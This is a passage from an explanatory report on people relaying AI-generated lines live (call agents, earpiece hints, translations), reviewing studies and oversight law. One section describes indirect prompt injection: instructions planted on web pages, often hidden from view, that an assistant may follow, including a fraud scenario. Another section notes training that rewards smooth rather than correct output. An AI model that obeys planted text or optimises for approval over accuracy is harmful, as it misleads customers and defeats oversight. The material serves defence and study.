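Listeners might still question odd replies that speakers pass on. In a later study in the thesis, 108 adults talked to Cleverbot for ten minutes. About half heard its replies from a person and the rest read them on a screen. Within each group, roughly half knew beforehand that the words came from a chatbot. Corti counted how often people responded to 3,612 of the chatbot's replies by trying to clear up a misunderstanding, for example by asking "What do you mean by that?"

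People asked most often when they faced a human speaker and didn't know about the chatbot. The odds of asking (the chance that they asked divided by the chance that they didn't) were 32% lower when the replies appeared on a screen and 41% lower when people knew about the chatbot. They apparently tried less hard to understand a partner they believed was a machine.

Cleverbot cleared up the misunderstanding only about 22% of the time. When it failed, even the people who believed they were talking to an ordinary person often let the matter drop:

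| Response to a failed clarification | Average share |
|---|---|
| Carried on as if the reply made sense | 52% |
| Asked again | 29% |
| Changed the subject | 19% |

In one conversation, a participant asked a speaker to explain a remark. The speaker replied, "What is it like to be a human?" and the participant simply answered the question.

Customers therefore can't be relied on to catch what an agent misses. Telling them that an AI supplies the agent's words is more honest, but on this evidence it could make them less likely to question a confusing reply. But a customer who is owed money has more reason to persist than a volunteer making small talk, and an agent who hears "What do you mean?" can stop and think, whereas the echoborg's speaker had to wait for the chatbot's next line. Neither difference helps with "40 days", because it is clear and gives the customer nothing to ask about.

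The study's transcripts also can't show whether the speaker dropped one of Cleverbot's words or replaced it with a more sensible one, because Corti made them from Cleverbot's text logs, which record what the chatbot produced.

### Hints, scripts and translations

The speaker in an echoborg repeats all the words the AI supplies. Users of live assistance usually have more freedom to decide what to say, but how well they decide depends on what they can check the AI's words against.

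| Use | What the speaker can check it against | An error that is hard to catch |
|---|---|---|
| A hint of a few words | Their own memory | A familiar name that belongs to someone else |
| A full script | The conversation, and whatever they know about the subject | A wrong figure for a rule they never learned |
| A translation from a language they don't know | The context and the other person's manner | A missing "not" |

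#### Hints

LlamaPIE, the earpiece assistant built by Chen and colleagues, gives hints. Fifteen people each spent three to five minutes studying a topic, such as DNA computing or the life of a fictional person, then answered three questions about it in conversation. They did this once without help, once with LlamaPIE and once with a chatbot they could consult on a web page.

| Help | Correct answers | Average time before answering |
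|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 3.3 seconds |
| Whispered hints | 87% | 4.9 seconds |
| Chatbot on a web page | 89% | 13.4 seconds |

The wearers had just read the material, so they could probably recognise many answers they couldn't recall. This is the best case for reviewing a hint, because the person has the knowledge to judge it and only needs reminding. But a wrong name from the same passage might also have sounded familiar, and the comparison didn't test this with deliberately wrong whispers.

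The usual way of rating these hints also gives higher scores to hints that wearers pass on. Chen and colleagues used a five-point scale that gives the top score to a highly relevant hint the wearer uses immediately, and a three to a relevant hint the wearer doesn't act on. A wearer who sensibly rejected a doubtful hint could therefore lower the assistant's score.

Wrong hints may be common. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, Talukder and Haque (2026) tested assistants with the same general design as LlamaPIE on 866 written dialogues, which contained 3,356 moments when the wearer needed a hint. Depending on the model, 17% to 19% of the hints at those moments were made up. Another 24% to 36% drew on real information but gave the wrong answer. When the assistant also had to decide when to speak, 23.5% of its hints came at moments when it should have stayed silent.

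A language model had written the dialogues and chosen one correct hint for each moment, so some of the "wrong" hints may have been usable. Nobody spoke the hints aloud, either. Still, if error rates in real use are similar, wearers will meet errors often enough to stay fairly alert. But a two-word hint offers few clues that it is wrong, because it has no grammar to check and a made-up surname looks much like a real one.

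#### Scripts

AI assistants in call centres often suggest whole replies. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents who answered questions by text chat, many with suggestions from an AI. On average, those who had the AI followed about 38% of its suggestions.

The agents clearly did not relay everything, but the figure doesn't show whether they rejected the right suggestions, because an agent who ignored 62% of suggestions at random would produce the same figure. Agents may also ignore a suggestion because they have already typed their own answer. In a chat they can edit a reply before sending it, whereas an agent on the telephone has to decide whether to say a doubtful word before reaching it.

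A full script gives the agent more to judge than a hint does. The agent can notice that a sentence is garbled, contradicts the previous one or answers a different question. The agent also doesn't have to compose a reply, which on Pashler's account should leave more attention for checking.

#### Translations

Phone apps and earbuds can now translate a conversation as it happens by turning speech into text, translating it, and displaying or speaking the result. Suppose a clinic receptionist uses one to talk to a patient whose language they don't speak. The patient says, "I am not allergic to penicillin", but the translation leaves out the "not", and the receptionist writes down an allergy the patient doesn't have.

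The receptionist could catch nonsense or an answer that doesn't fit the question, but nothing in this sentence is odd. Simultaneous interpreters can at least compare a prompt with speech they understand. When the software speaks the receptionist's words to the patient, the receptionist can't detect even gibberish. Asking the patient to confirm the answer helps, though the question and the confirmation pass through the same software. Asking again in different words is safer, because the software is less likely to make the same mistake twice.

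### How planted text reaches the speaker

Injected content can enter any of these systems through the material they process. An assistant built on a language model usually receives its operator's instructions and outside material as one stretch of text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) explains that the assistant has no reliable way to tell the two apart, so it may treat a sentence on a web page as an instruction.

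In a call centre, the outside material includes the caller's words, which the software transcribes, and any page or document that the assistant looks up. Agents also hear the caller, so they have some chance of noticing a remark that makes sense only if it is meant for the software. They don't normally see the pages that the assistant reads.

Khodayari and colleagues measured how common such instructions are on the web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of an October 2025 collection from the public archive Common Crawl, for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Site operators had placed 81% of them, and fewer than 2% were in comments and other posts by users.

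Many had aims other than fraud, such as keeping AI systems from using a site's content, identifying automated visitors or improving someone's reputation. In a slightly larger collection that included two other sources, about 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. An agent who opened the page to check a suspicious answer might therefore see nothing wrong.

Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing planted instructions, and the models seldom followed those instructions. Some smaller models followed them up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, but the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. Even at 8%, an assistant that read pages at random would follow a planted instruction less than once in a million pages.

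That estimate is reassuring about accidental exposure but not about a deliberate attack, because a fraudster would choose a page that a particular company's assistant is likely to read, or simply phone the company. The search also looked for wording typical of instructions to an AI, so it would miss a page that could mislead an assistant just by stating a false refund rule.

Much of what the researchers found would be easy for a speaker to catch. The most common template was a request for random numbers, and an agent who saw a string of digits instead of a refund date would presumably stop. Text written to suit the conversation would be harder to catch. The agent may never have seen a planted line before, and people are most likely to miss things they rarely encounter.

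### A direct test

None of these studies planted errors or injected content in an AI's live prompts and counted how often the speakers passed them on. The tests of the interpreting tool SmarTerp came closest, but they included only five wrong items, all accidental, and the interpreters could hear the correct version. An experiment like the following would fill the gap.

Participants would train as telephone agents for a fictional electricity company. They would learn half of its rules well enough to pass a test and never see the other half. Actors would then call them with questions while an assistant supplied a line about every 15 seconds, or 500 lines over two sessions of about an hour each. Unlike the echoborg's speaker, participants would be free to change or skip any line. The researchers would tell them this, and also that the assistant is usually right and that they are responsible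 for what they say.

The experiment would need at least four groups, each with 120 people:

| Group | Task | Anomalies in 500 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Read the lines on a screen while talking to customers | 10 |
| Earpiece | Hear the lines while talking to customers | 10 |
| Frequent errors | Same as the screen group | 100 |
| Silent review | Follow recorded calls and flag bad lines at the same pace, without speaking | 10 |

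Comparing the screen group with the silent reviewers would show how many errors people miss because they also have to hold the conversation. The earpiece group would show whether spoken prompts are harder to check than written ones. The group with frequent errors would show how much people miss because errors are rare.

The anomalies would be divided equally among garbled lines, nonsense, irrelevant lines, plausible falsehoods and planted text that fits the context. In the groups with ten anomalies, each person would meet two of each kind. One of the two falsehoods would concern a rule the person had learned, and the other a rule they had not. With 120 people per group, each of these groups would have 240 chances to catch each kind of anomaly. If the true hit rate were about 50%, the estimate would be accurate to within roughly seven percentage points, allowing for differences in how careful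 people are. The study could use fewer people if each met more anomalies, but then errors would no longer be rare.

In the groups that speak, researchers would compare a recording of each person's voice with the lines supplied. For each anomaly, they would note whether the person passed it on, restored the correct wording, stopped before saying it or corrected it afterwards. They would also count how many faulty words the person said before stopping, which would replace the guesses in the time budget with measurements. For the false-alarm rate, they would count the lines without anomalies that people rejected or changed the meaning of, ignoring harmless rewording.

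Reddy's experience shows why they would also need a measure of what people notice. In the second session, participants could press a foot pedal whenever a line seemed wrong, leaving their voice and hands free. Someone who pressed the pedal but said the line anyway would have noticed the problem without acting on it. The first session should have no pedal, because it would remind people to check.

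The researchers couldn't reveal the planted lines in advance, and some participants might be upset to learn that they had sent a customer to a fraudster. The researchers would need to explain promptly afterwards that the customers were actors. Corti's studies suggest that people accept this kind of deception when researchers explain it well. None of the 134 people he deceived objected when they learned the truth.

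Translation would need a separate experiment, in which people pass on English translations of speech in a language they don't know. They should catch some nonsense, but they would have little basis for flagging a plausible mistranslation more often than a correct translation. If they did, they would have to be picking up cues from the context or the other person's voice, which designers could try to make easier to notice.

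## What would make the person's review count as oversight

An experiment could measure how many errors a call agent catches, but it couldn't determine how good the checking has to be before a company can call it oversight. Legislators and scholars have proposed tests that mostly concern the conditions in which the person works, such as what they know and whether they have the authority to reject the machine's output. None of these tests sets a minimum share of errors that the person must catch.

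### Legal tests

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The current text, which the European Commission publishes online, requires the companies that build these systems (providers) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
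- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These duties don't apply yet. Under Article 113, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in an annex to the Act. The National Law Review reports that the EU postponed them in July 2026 from the original date of 2 August 2026.

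Most live assistance will fall outside these rules even then. Annex III covers systems that classify emergency calls, assess people's credit, price life and health insurance, judge whether someone qualifies for public benefits, or help authorities examine asylum applications. An assistant that tells an emergency operator how urgent a call is would be covered. The annex doesn't mention earpiece assistants, prompts for call agents or captions for interpreters.

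The high-risk category includes safety components in the electricity supply, but an assistant that answers questions about refunds is unlikely to be one. The introduction to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance or service efficiency. Other cases, such as captions for an interpreter at an asylum interview, are less clear. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offer practical examples to help companies and regulators decide.

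Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can't avoid the restriction by having an employee rubber-stamp the computer's decision. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection regulators wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, which requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

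The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it, and it lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

Refusing someone credit is a decision of this kind, but quoting a refund date is not. If software decides to refuse and an agent only reads out the refusal, the decision is still automated. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

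Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. In a call centre, the context includes queue length and the agent's targets, which the software provider doesn't control. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a competent agent with authority may still not have time to review the output.

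### What a warning achieves

Experiments can test whether awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 requires, helps people catch errors. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify pictures of tissue by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each picture. Its answer was always wrong for pictures with a 60/40 split between the colours and right for all the others. The table shows how often people also got the 60/40 pictures wrong while they had the AI's help.

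| Experiment | Warning | Errors with the warning | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 175 people | 20% of the recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| Second, 198 people | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% |
| Third, 243 people | Same as in the second | 32% | 35% |

The warnings helped in the first two experiments but made no reliable difference in the third. Another group in the first experiment was told that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information as the warning, and had an error rate of 20%. That rate didn't differ reliably from the rate in either of the other groups.

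The third experiment also included people who had no AI, and they got only 4% of the same pictures wrong. The AI's advice therefore led many people into mistakes they would have avoided on their own. More than four in five of those who had the AI said afterwards that they had noticed it making errors. On average, they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%. People can evidently know roughly how often a system is wrong and still follow its wrong advice. A company could meet the awareness requirement with a warning on the login screen, and its agents could still catch hardly any more errors.

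A warning takes almost no effort to add, though, and in the first experiment it didn't make people less accurate on the pictures the AI got right. It is worth including but is weak evidence that anyone is overseeing the system.

### Responsibility without control

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green reviewed such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. The rules then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the person in charge. A call centre could similarly answer criticism by pointing out that a trained agent sees every line. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their planned oversight works, and then to submit the plan to public review.

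That agent can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. This can easily happen with live assistance, because the customer hears the agent say "40 days" and the call recording doesn't capture what the assistant displayed. Unless the company keeps a separate record of the display, the agent can't prove where the figure came from. The speaker doesn't always take the blame, however. After the KTVU broadcast, it fell on three producers and an intern rather than on the anchor.

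*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that people may get worse at overseeing AI the longer they do it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). The paper is about AI agents, programs that carry out many steps for a user and ask for approval as they go. The user has to judge each step while pursuing their own goal, gets more text than they can read, and stops looking closely after enough requests. The user also gets less practice at the task itself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

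Mitchell and colleagues also fear a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of quality, and tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training will favour smooth text over correct text. A call centre would create the same loop if it trained its assistant to treat every line an agent read out as a successful suggestion, including lines with mistakes the agent missed.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an AI agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. This is their reply to the objection that users will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. A call agent's position is in between, because each line is short but the call agent has to deal with it immediately.

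Vicente and Matute found some evidence that using AI impairs later judgement. After they switched the AI off in their third experiment, people who had used it without a warning still got 24% of the critical pictures wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never had its help. Those who had seen the warning got 15% wrong, which didn't differ reliably from the 6%. The test came straight after the AI-assisted part, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Live assistance could even add to an agent's knowledge, since someone who reads out a correct refund rule hundreds of times may well learn it.

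### Whether a weak check is worth having

A person who catches only some errors can still be useful. If an agent stops 30% of false statements, customers don't hear those statements. The agent may also notice that a caller is confused, and can call back to correct a mistake and tell the company what the assistant keeps getting wrong. Customers can complain to the agent, who can explain what happened and, with enough authority, put it right.

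Green's objection applies when the agent replaces a better safeguard. Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 lines containing 50 errors, and the company can use a program that compares each line with its rulebook. These figures are invented:

| Safeguard | Errors that reach customers |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| An agent who catches 30% | 35 |
| A program that catches 80% | 10 |
| Both, if their misses are unrelated | 7 |

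If the company keeps the program and adds the agent's check, errors fall from 10 to 7. If it drops the program because a human sees every line, errors rise from 10 to 35. The agent does the same work in both cases. Defenders of imperfect human checks usually have the first case in mind, while critics are usually thinking of the second.

Accountability also depends on what the agent could have done. It seems fair to hold an agent responsible for reading out obvious gibberish, but not for a wrong figure in a rule that nobody taught them. The company chose the assistant, the training and the pace of work, so it should answer for errors that an attentive agent would probably miss.

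### One agent on one call

The legal tests and the evidence on timing suggest defining meaningful oversight as review by a person who has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and who uses them. The table applies these conditions, along with those of Article 14, to an agent at the electricity company who reads answers aloud as soon as they appear on the screen. The law doesn't require oversight of such a call, but its conditions are a useful standard.

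| Condition | Whether the agent meets it |
|---|---|
| Knows the system's limits | Partly, if training covers its typical errors |
| Is aware of automation bias | Yes, after a warning, though this may not change what the agent does |
| Can interpret the output | Usually, since each line is an ordinary sentence |
| Has the relevant information | Only for rules the agent remembers or can look up during the call |
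| Is competent to judge | Yes for an experienced agent on a familiar subject, otherwise doubtful |
| Has authority to reject a line | On paper, but a target for call length may discourage it |
| Can stop the system | The agent can stop reading, but can't take back words the customer has heard |
| Has time | Enough for some obvious faults, seldom enough to recall a rule |
| Uses these abilities | Unknown unless the company measures it |

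Article 14 doesn't mention time, but a regulator could reasonably say that effective oversight requires it. People reading aloud look only about half a second ahead of their voice, so this agent would have said "40 days" before finishing even a fairly quick check. The agent can't use their authority to reject an answer until they realise something is wrong with it.

This agent could count as a reviewer of nonsense and badly garbled lines, at least when paying attention, but mostly just passes on figures, procedures and well-made injected content. A company that said its staff oversee every answer would be wrong about the answers that matter most. It could make the claim more accurate by changing the agent's working conditions.

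### Time to check

Software could make the agent pause before high-stakes statements, such as payment instructions, telephone numbers and legal deadlines. It might display "To release the refund, ring our payments partner" but hide the telephone number until the agent has opened the company's procedure and confirmed that the partner appears there. The agent would then check before speaking, instead of trying to stop mid-sentence.

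Pausing only on high-stakes lines adds little time. If an agent gets 500 lines in two hours and 5% of them are high-stakes, a three-second pause on each adds 75 seconds, whereas pausing on every line would add 25 minutes. Opening a document takes longer, but the company could require that step only for payments. The software has to identify which lines are high-stakes, and a fraudster could try to avoid the wording that triggers a pause.

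A pause also gives people time to check but doesn't ensure that they do. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues on figures from company reports, the time reviewers took had almost no correlation with their accuracy, although the two were linked once the researchers allowed for age, attitudes to AI and other differences. Mitchell and colleagues recommend "strategic friction" such as pauses but don't test it, and they cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. An agent who finds the pauses annoying may click through them.

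The agent could also choose when to receive help. Jarvis, a speech program that joins video meetings, does something similar. It follows the discussion, compares it with a document it received beforehand, and corrects factual mistakes that the group does not correct. In *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026), 23 people tried the program in 14 live sessions. At first, it spoke whenever it found an opening. In the next part, it raised a virtual hand and waited for someone to say "Go ahead, agent."

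| Participants' rating, out of 5 | Speaks on its own | Raises its hand |
|---|---|---|
| Not intrusive | 3.57 | 4.70 |
| Did not interrupt others | 3.83 | 4.57 |

Ten participants preferred Jarvis to raise its hand, five preferred it to speak on its own, and eight said it depended. Participants always tried the raised hand second, so some of the improvement may reflect their getting used to Jarvis. The median wait for permission was 6.5 seconds, but a tenth of the waits lasted more than 50 seconds, and nine contributions expired because nobody responded within a minute.

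An icon could show a call agent that an answer is ready, and the agent could open the answer after finishing a sentence. The agent would then not have to read while talking, which made people miss more errors in Baddeley's experiment. But a caller will not tolerate a delay as easily as colleagues in a meeting. Jarvis's users were also deciding when to listen to it, not whether it was right, so the study doesn't show that asking permission helps people catch a machine's errors.

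### The right to say "let me check"

An agent who doubts a line often has nothing to put in its place. Speakers tend to wait until they have a correction ready before interrupting themselves. A stock phrase such as "let me check that for you" would give the agent something to say instead. The agent could then look up the rule, ask a colleague or ring the customer back.

Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests that how easy it is to reject the AI's output could matter. Half of their reviewers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to supply a figure missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. They were right slightly more often overall (68% against 66%), although the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis. Making rejection easier would therefore probably lead agents to stop more false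 statements but also to question more true ones.

In live assistance, checking is often worth the time, because a needless check might take half a minute, whereas sending a customer to a fraudster could empty their bank account. But if errors are rare, most checks would find nothing. An agent who pauses to check ten times a day, for 30 seconds each time, spends five minutes on it. Managers would have to exclude those minutes from any call-length target, or agents would hurt their own performance figures by using their right to check.

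Nobody in these experiments had such a phrase to use. It also wouldn't help with errors the person doesn't suspect, so payment instructions need a compulsory check as well.

### Hints, and answering first

An assistant could give the agent a hint, such as "refund: 14 days", instead of a complete sentence. The agent would have to interpret the hint and fit it to the customer's question, so they should notice if it is irrelevant. Lambert's comparison of interpreting with shadowing suggests that rewording makes people think more about meaning, but nobody has tested whether people catch more errors with hints than with scripts. A hint also contains fewer clues that something is wrong, and composing a sentence may distract the agent from judging the fact. Companies would still need full scripts for statements that the law requires word for word.

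The agent could also answer first. When a customer asks about a refund, the agent enters the number of days they expect before the assistant's figure appears. If the agent enters "14" and the screen then shows "40", the conflict is obvious. Mitchell and colleagues recommend committing to an answer in this way because people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own. The agents' entries would also give the company a record of what its agents know.

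Answering first doesn't remove the machine's influence. Participants in the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues answered before they saw the system's answer, and wrong advice still made their final answers less accurate. An agent who enters "14" and then sees a different number may decide that the system must know about a recent change. The software could prompt the agent to check the rulebook whenever the two answers differ, so that neither is accepted automatically. This takes a few seconds per question and doesn't help with rules the agent never learned.

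### Sources beside the claims

An agent who doesn't know the refund rule can check an answer against the passage behind it if the assistant shows that passage. Jarvis shows it by dividing the document into numbered sentences. The language model may cite a sentence only by its number, and ordinary software then retrieves the original wording. The model therefore can't invent a quotation, though it can still misunderstand a sentence.

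In the live sessions, Jarvis began showing its sources in the third part. The display scrolled to the relevant page and marked the passage.

| Measure | Without the source shown | With the source shown |
|---|---|---|
| Could check where an answer came from, out of 5 | 2.26 | 4.65 |
| Trusted the answer, out of 5 | 2.48 | 4.74 |
| Said they looked at the source | 8 of 23 | 18 of 23 |

Twenty-one of the 23 participants preferred to have the source on the screen. The page and quotation matched the evidence in 84 of 87 cases, so people had good reason to trust them. But only one of Jarvis's 164 planned contributions was plainly wrong, and Jarvis didn't deliver it, so the sessions couldn't show whether people would use a source to reject a false answer. Greater trust would be harmful if it came merely from seeing a source, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took citations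 as a sign of accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a clearer display, but it didn't make people meaningfully better at judging a web agent's answers.

Reading a source also takes time. A single highlighted sentence such as "Refunds are paid within 14 days of the final bill" might take two seconds, while a page of conditions would take far too long. The source's origin matters for injected content, because a fraudster's web page will support the fraudster's instructions. The assistant should therefore take payment procedures only from documents that the company controls.

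### A second checker

Interpreters have a boothmate who listens without speaking, and a call centre could likewise have a second person or program check the lines. The AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a result before anyone acts on it for one use, remote biometric identification, which includes picking out a face in a crowd. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

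It is tempting to multiply the miss rates. If an agent and a colleague each miss 40% of errors, together they would seem to miss 40% of 40%, or 16%. The general formula is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The second checker's miss rate on errors the first checker missed equals the second checker's ordinary miss rate only if the two checkers' misses are independent.

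Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. The agent and the colleague each miss 10% of the obvious errors and 70% of the subtle ones, or 5 + 35 = 40 in total. Even if they work separately, both will miss about 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 obvious errors and 50 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24.5 subtle ones. That makes 25 errors, instead of the 100 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 they would both miss if all errors were equally hard to catch. The colleague misses 25 of the 40 errors that the agent missed, or 62.5%, because most of those errors are hard for everybody.

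A program with different weaknesses would do better. Suppose it also misses 40% of errors overall, but misses 70% of the errors that are obvious to people and only 10% of the subtle ones, such as figures that contradict the rulebook. The agent and the program would then miss the same 3.5 errors of each type.

| Second checker | Errors that both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Misses exactly the same errors as the agent | 40 |
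| Finds the same kinds of error difficult | 25 |
| Misses errors independently of the agent | 16 |
| Is good at the errors the agent finds difficult | 7 |

A second checker who sees the AI's answer first may make the same mistake as the agent. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can make their work look better than it is when the same suggestion has influenced them all. It would be better for the second checker to look up the refund period without seeing the assistant's line or the agent's verdict. The agent might also check less carefully, and so miss more errors, knowing that somebody else will check too.

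The Jarvis sessions suggest how much a person and a program can catch together. In each meeting, the lead participant deliberately made false statements about a research paper, 84 in all. Jarvis acted on 52 of them and the other participants corrected 10 more, so 22 (26%) went uncorrected. The other participants had read the paper and knew that someone would plant errors. Their 10 corrections still understate what they could have caught alone, because Jarvis often stepped in quickly.

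Jarvis also has weaknesses that matter for injected content. In tests on written conversations, it failed to flag 166 false claims, of which 117 were facts taken from a different paper and 49 were altered numbers. Oh and colleagues explain that it is harder to notice that a fact is missing from a document than that a number contradicts it. A fraudster's payments partner would be the harder kind to catch, since the company's rulebook probably doesn't mention it. The company could have the program reject any telephone number or payee that is not on an approved list.

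Two checkers also raise more false alarms than one. If each independently flags 5% of acceptable lines by mistake, and either can stop a line, together they will stop nearly 10% of acceptable lines. A human colleague for each agent costs another salary, unless one colleague covers several agents and follows several conversations. And unless the second check happens before the agent speaks, it can only correct what the customer has already heard.

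### Planted test errors

To find out whether its agents are reviewing the assistant's output, a company can add known errors to it and count how many they stop. Airport security services already do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Mitchell and colleagues call such items canaries, and suggest that an overseer who misses them should get a break, different work or more training. Green wanted evidence before anyone relied on human oversight, and planted errors would provide it. They might also make agents more watchful, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common.

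A company can learn little about an individual agent's accuracy from a small number of planted errors. If an agent catches 12 out of 20, the estimated hit rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%. Combining the results of many agents would give a firmer estimate. The company would also need to count false alarms, or it would reward agents who question everything. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Agents who catch misspelled words may still miss a false refund rule, and they could learn to recognise the style of the tests.

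Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and managers could use the results to judge performance. Agents who fear for their jobs may concentrate on finding the planted errors and neglect the caller.

In live assistance, an agent who misses a planted error says it to a customer. Airport software can reveal that a weapon is fake before the bag leaves the scanner, but a call centre can't withdraw a spoken sentence. It is therefore safest to plant convincing falsehoods and fraudulent instructions in practice calls with actors. Agents may be more alert if they recognise a practice call, so the company would have to mix these calls in with ordinary ones and tell agents beforehand that some callers will be actors.
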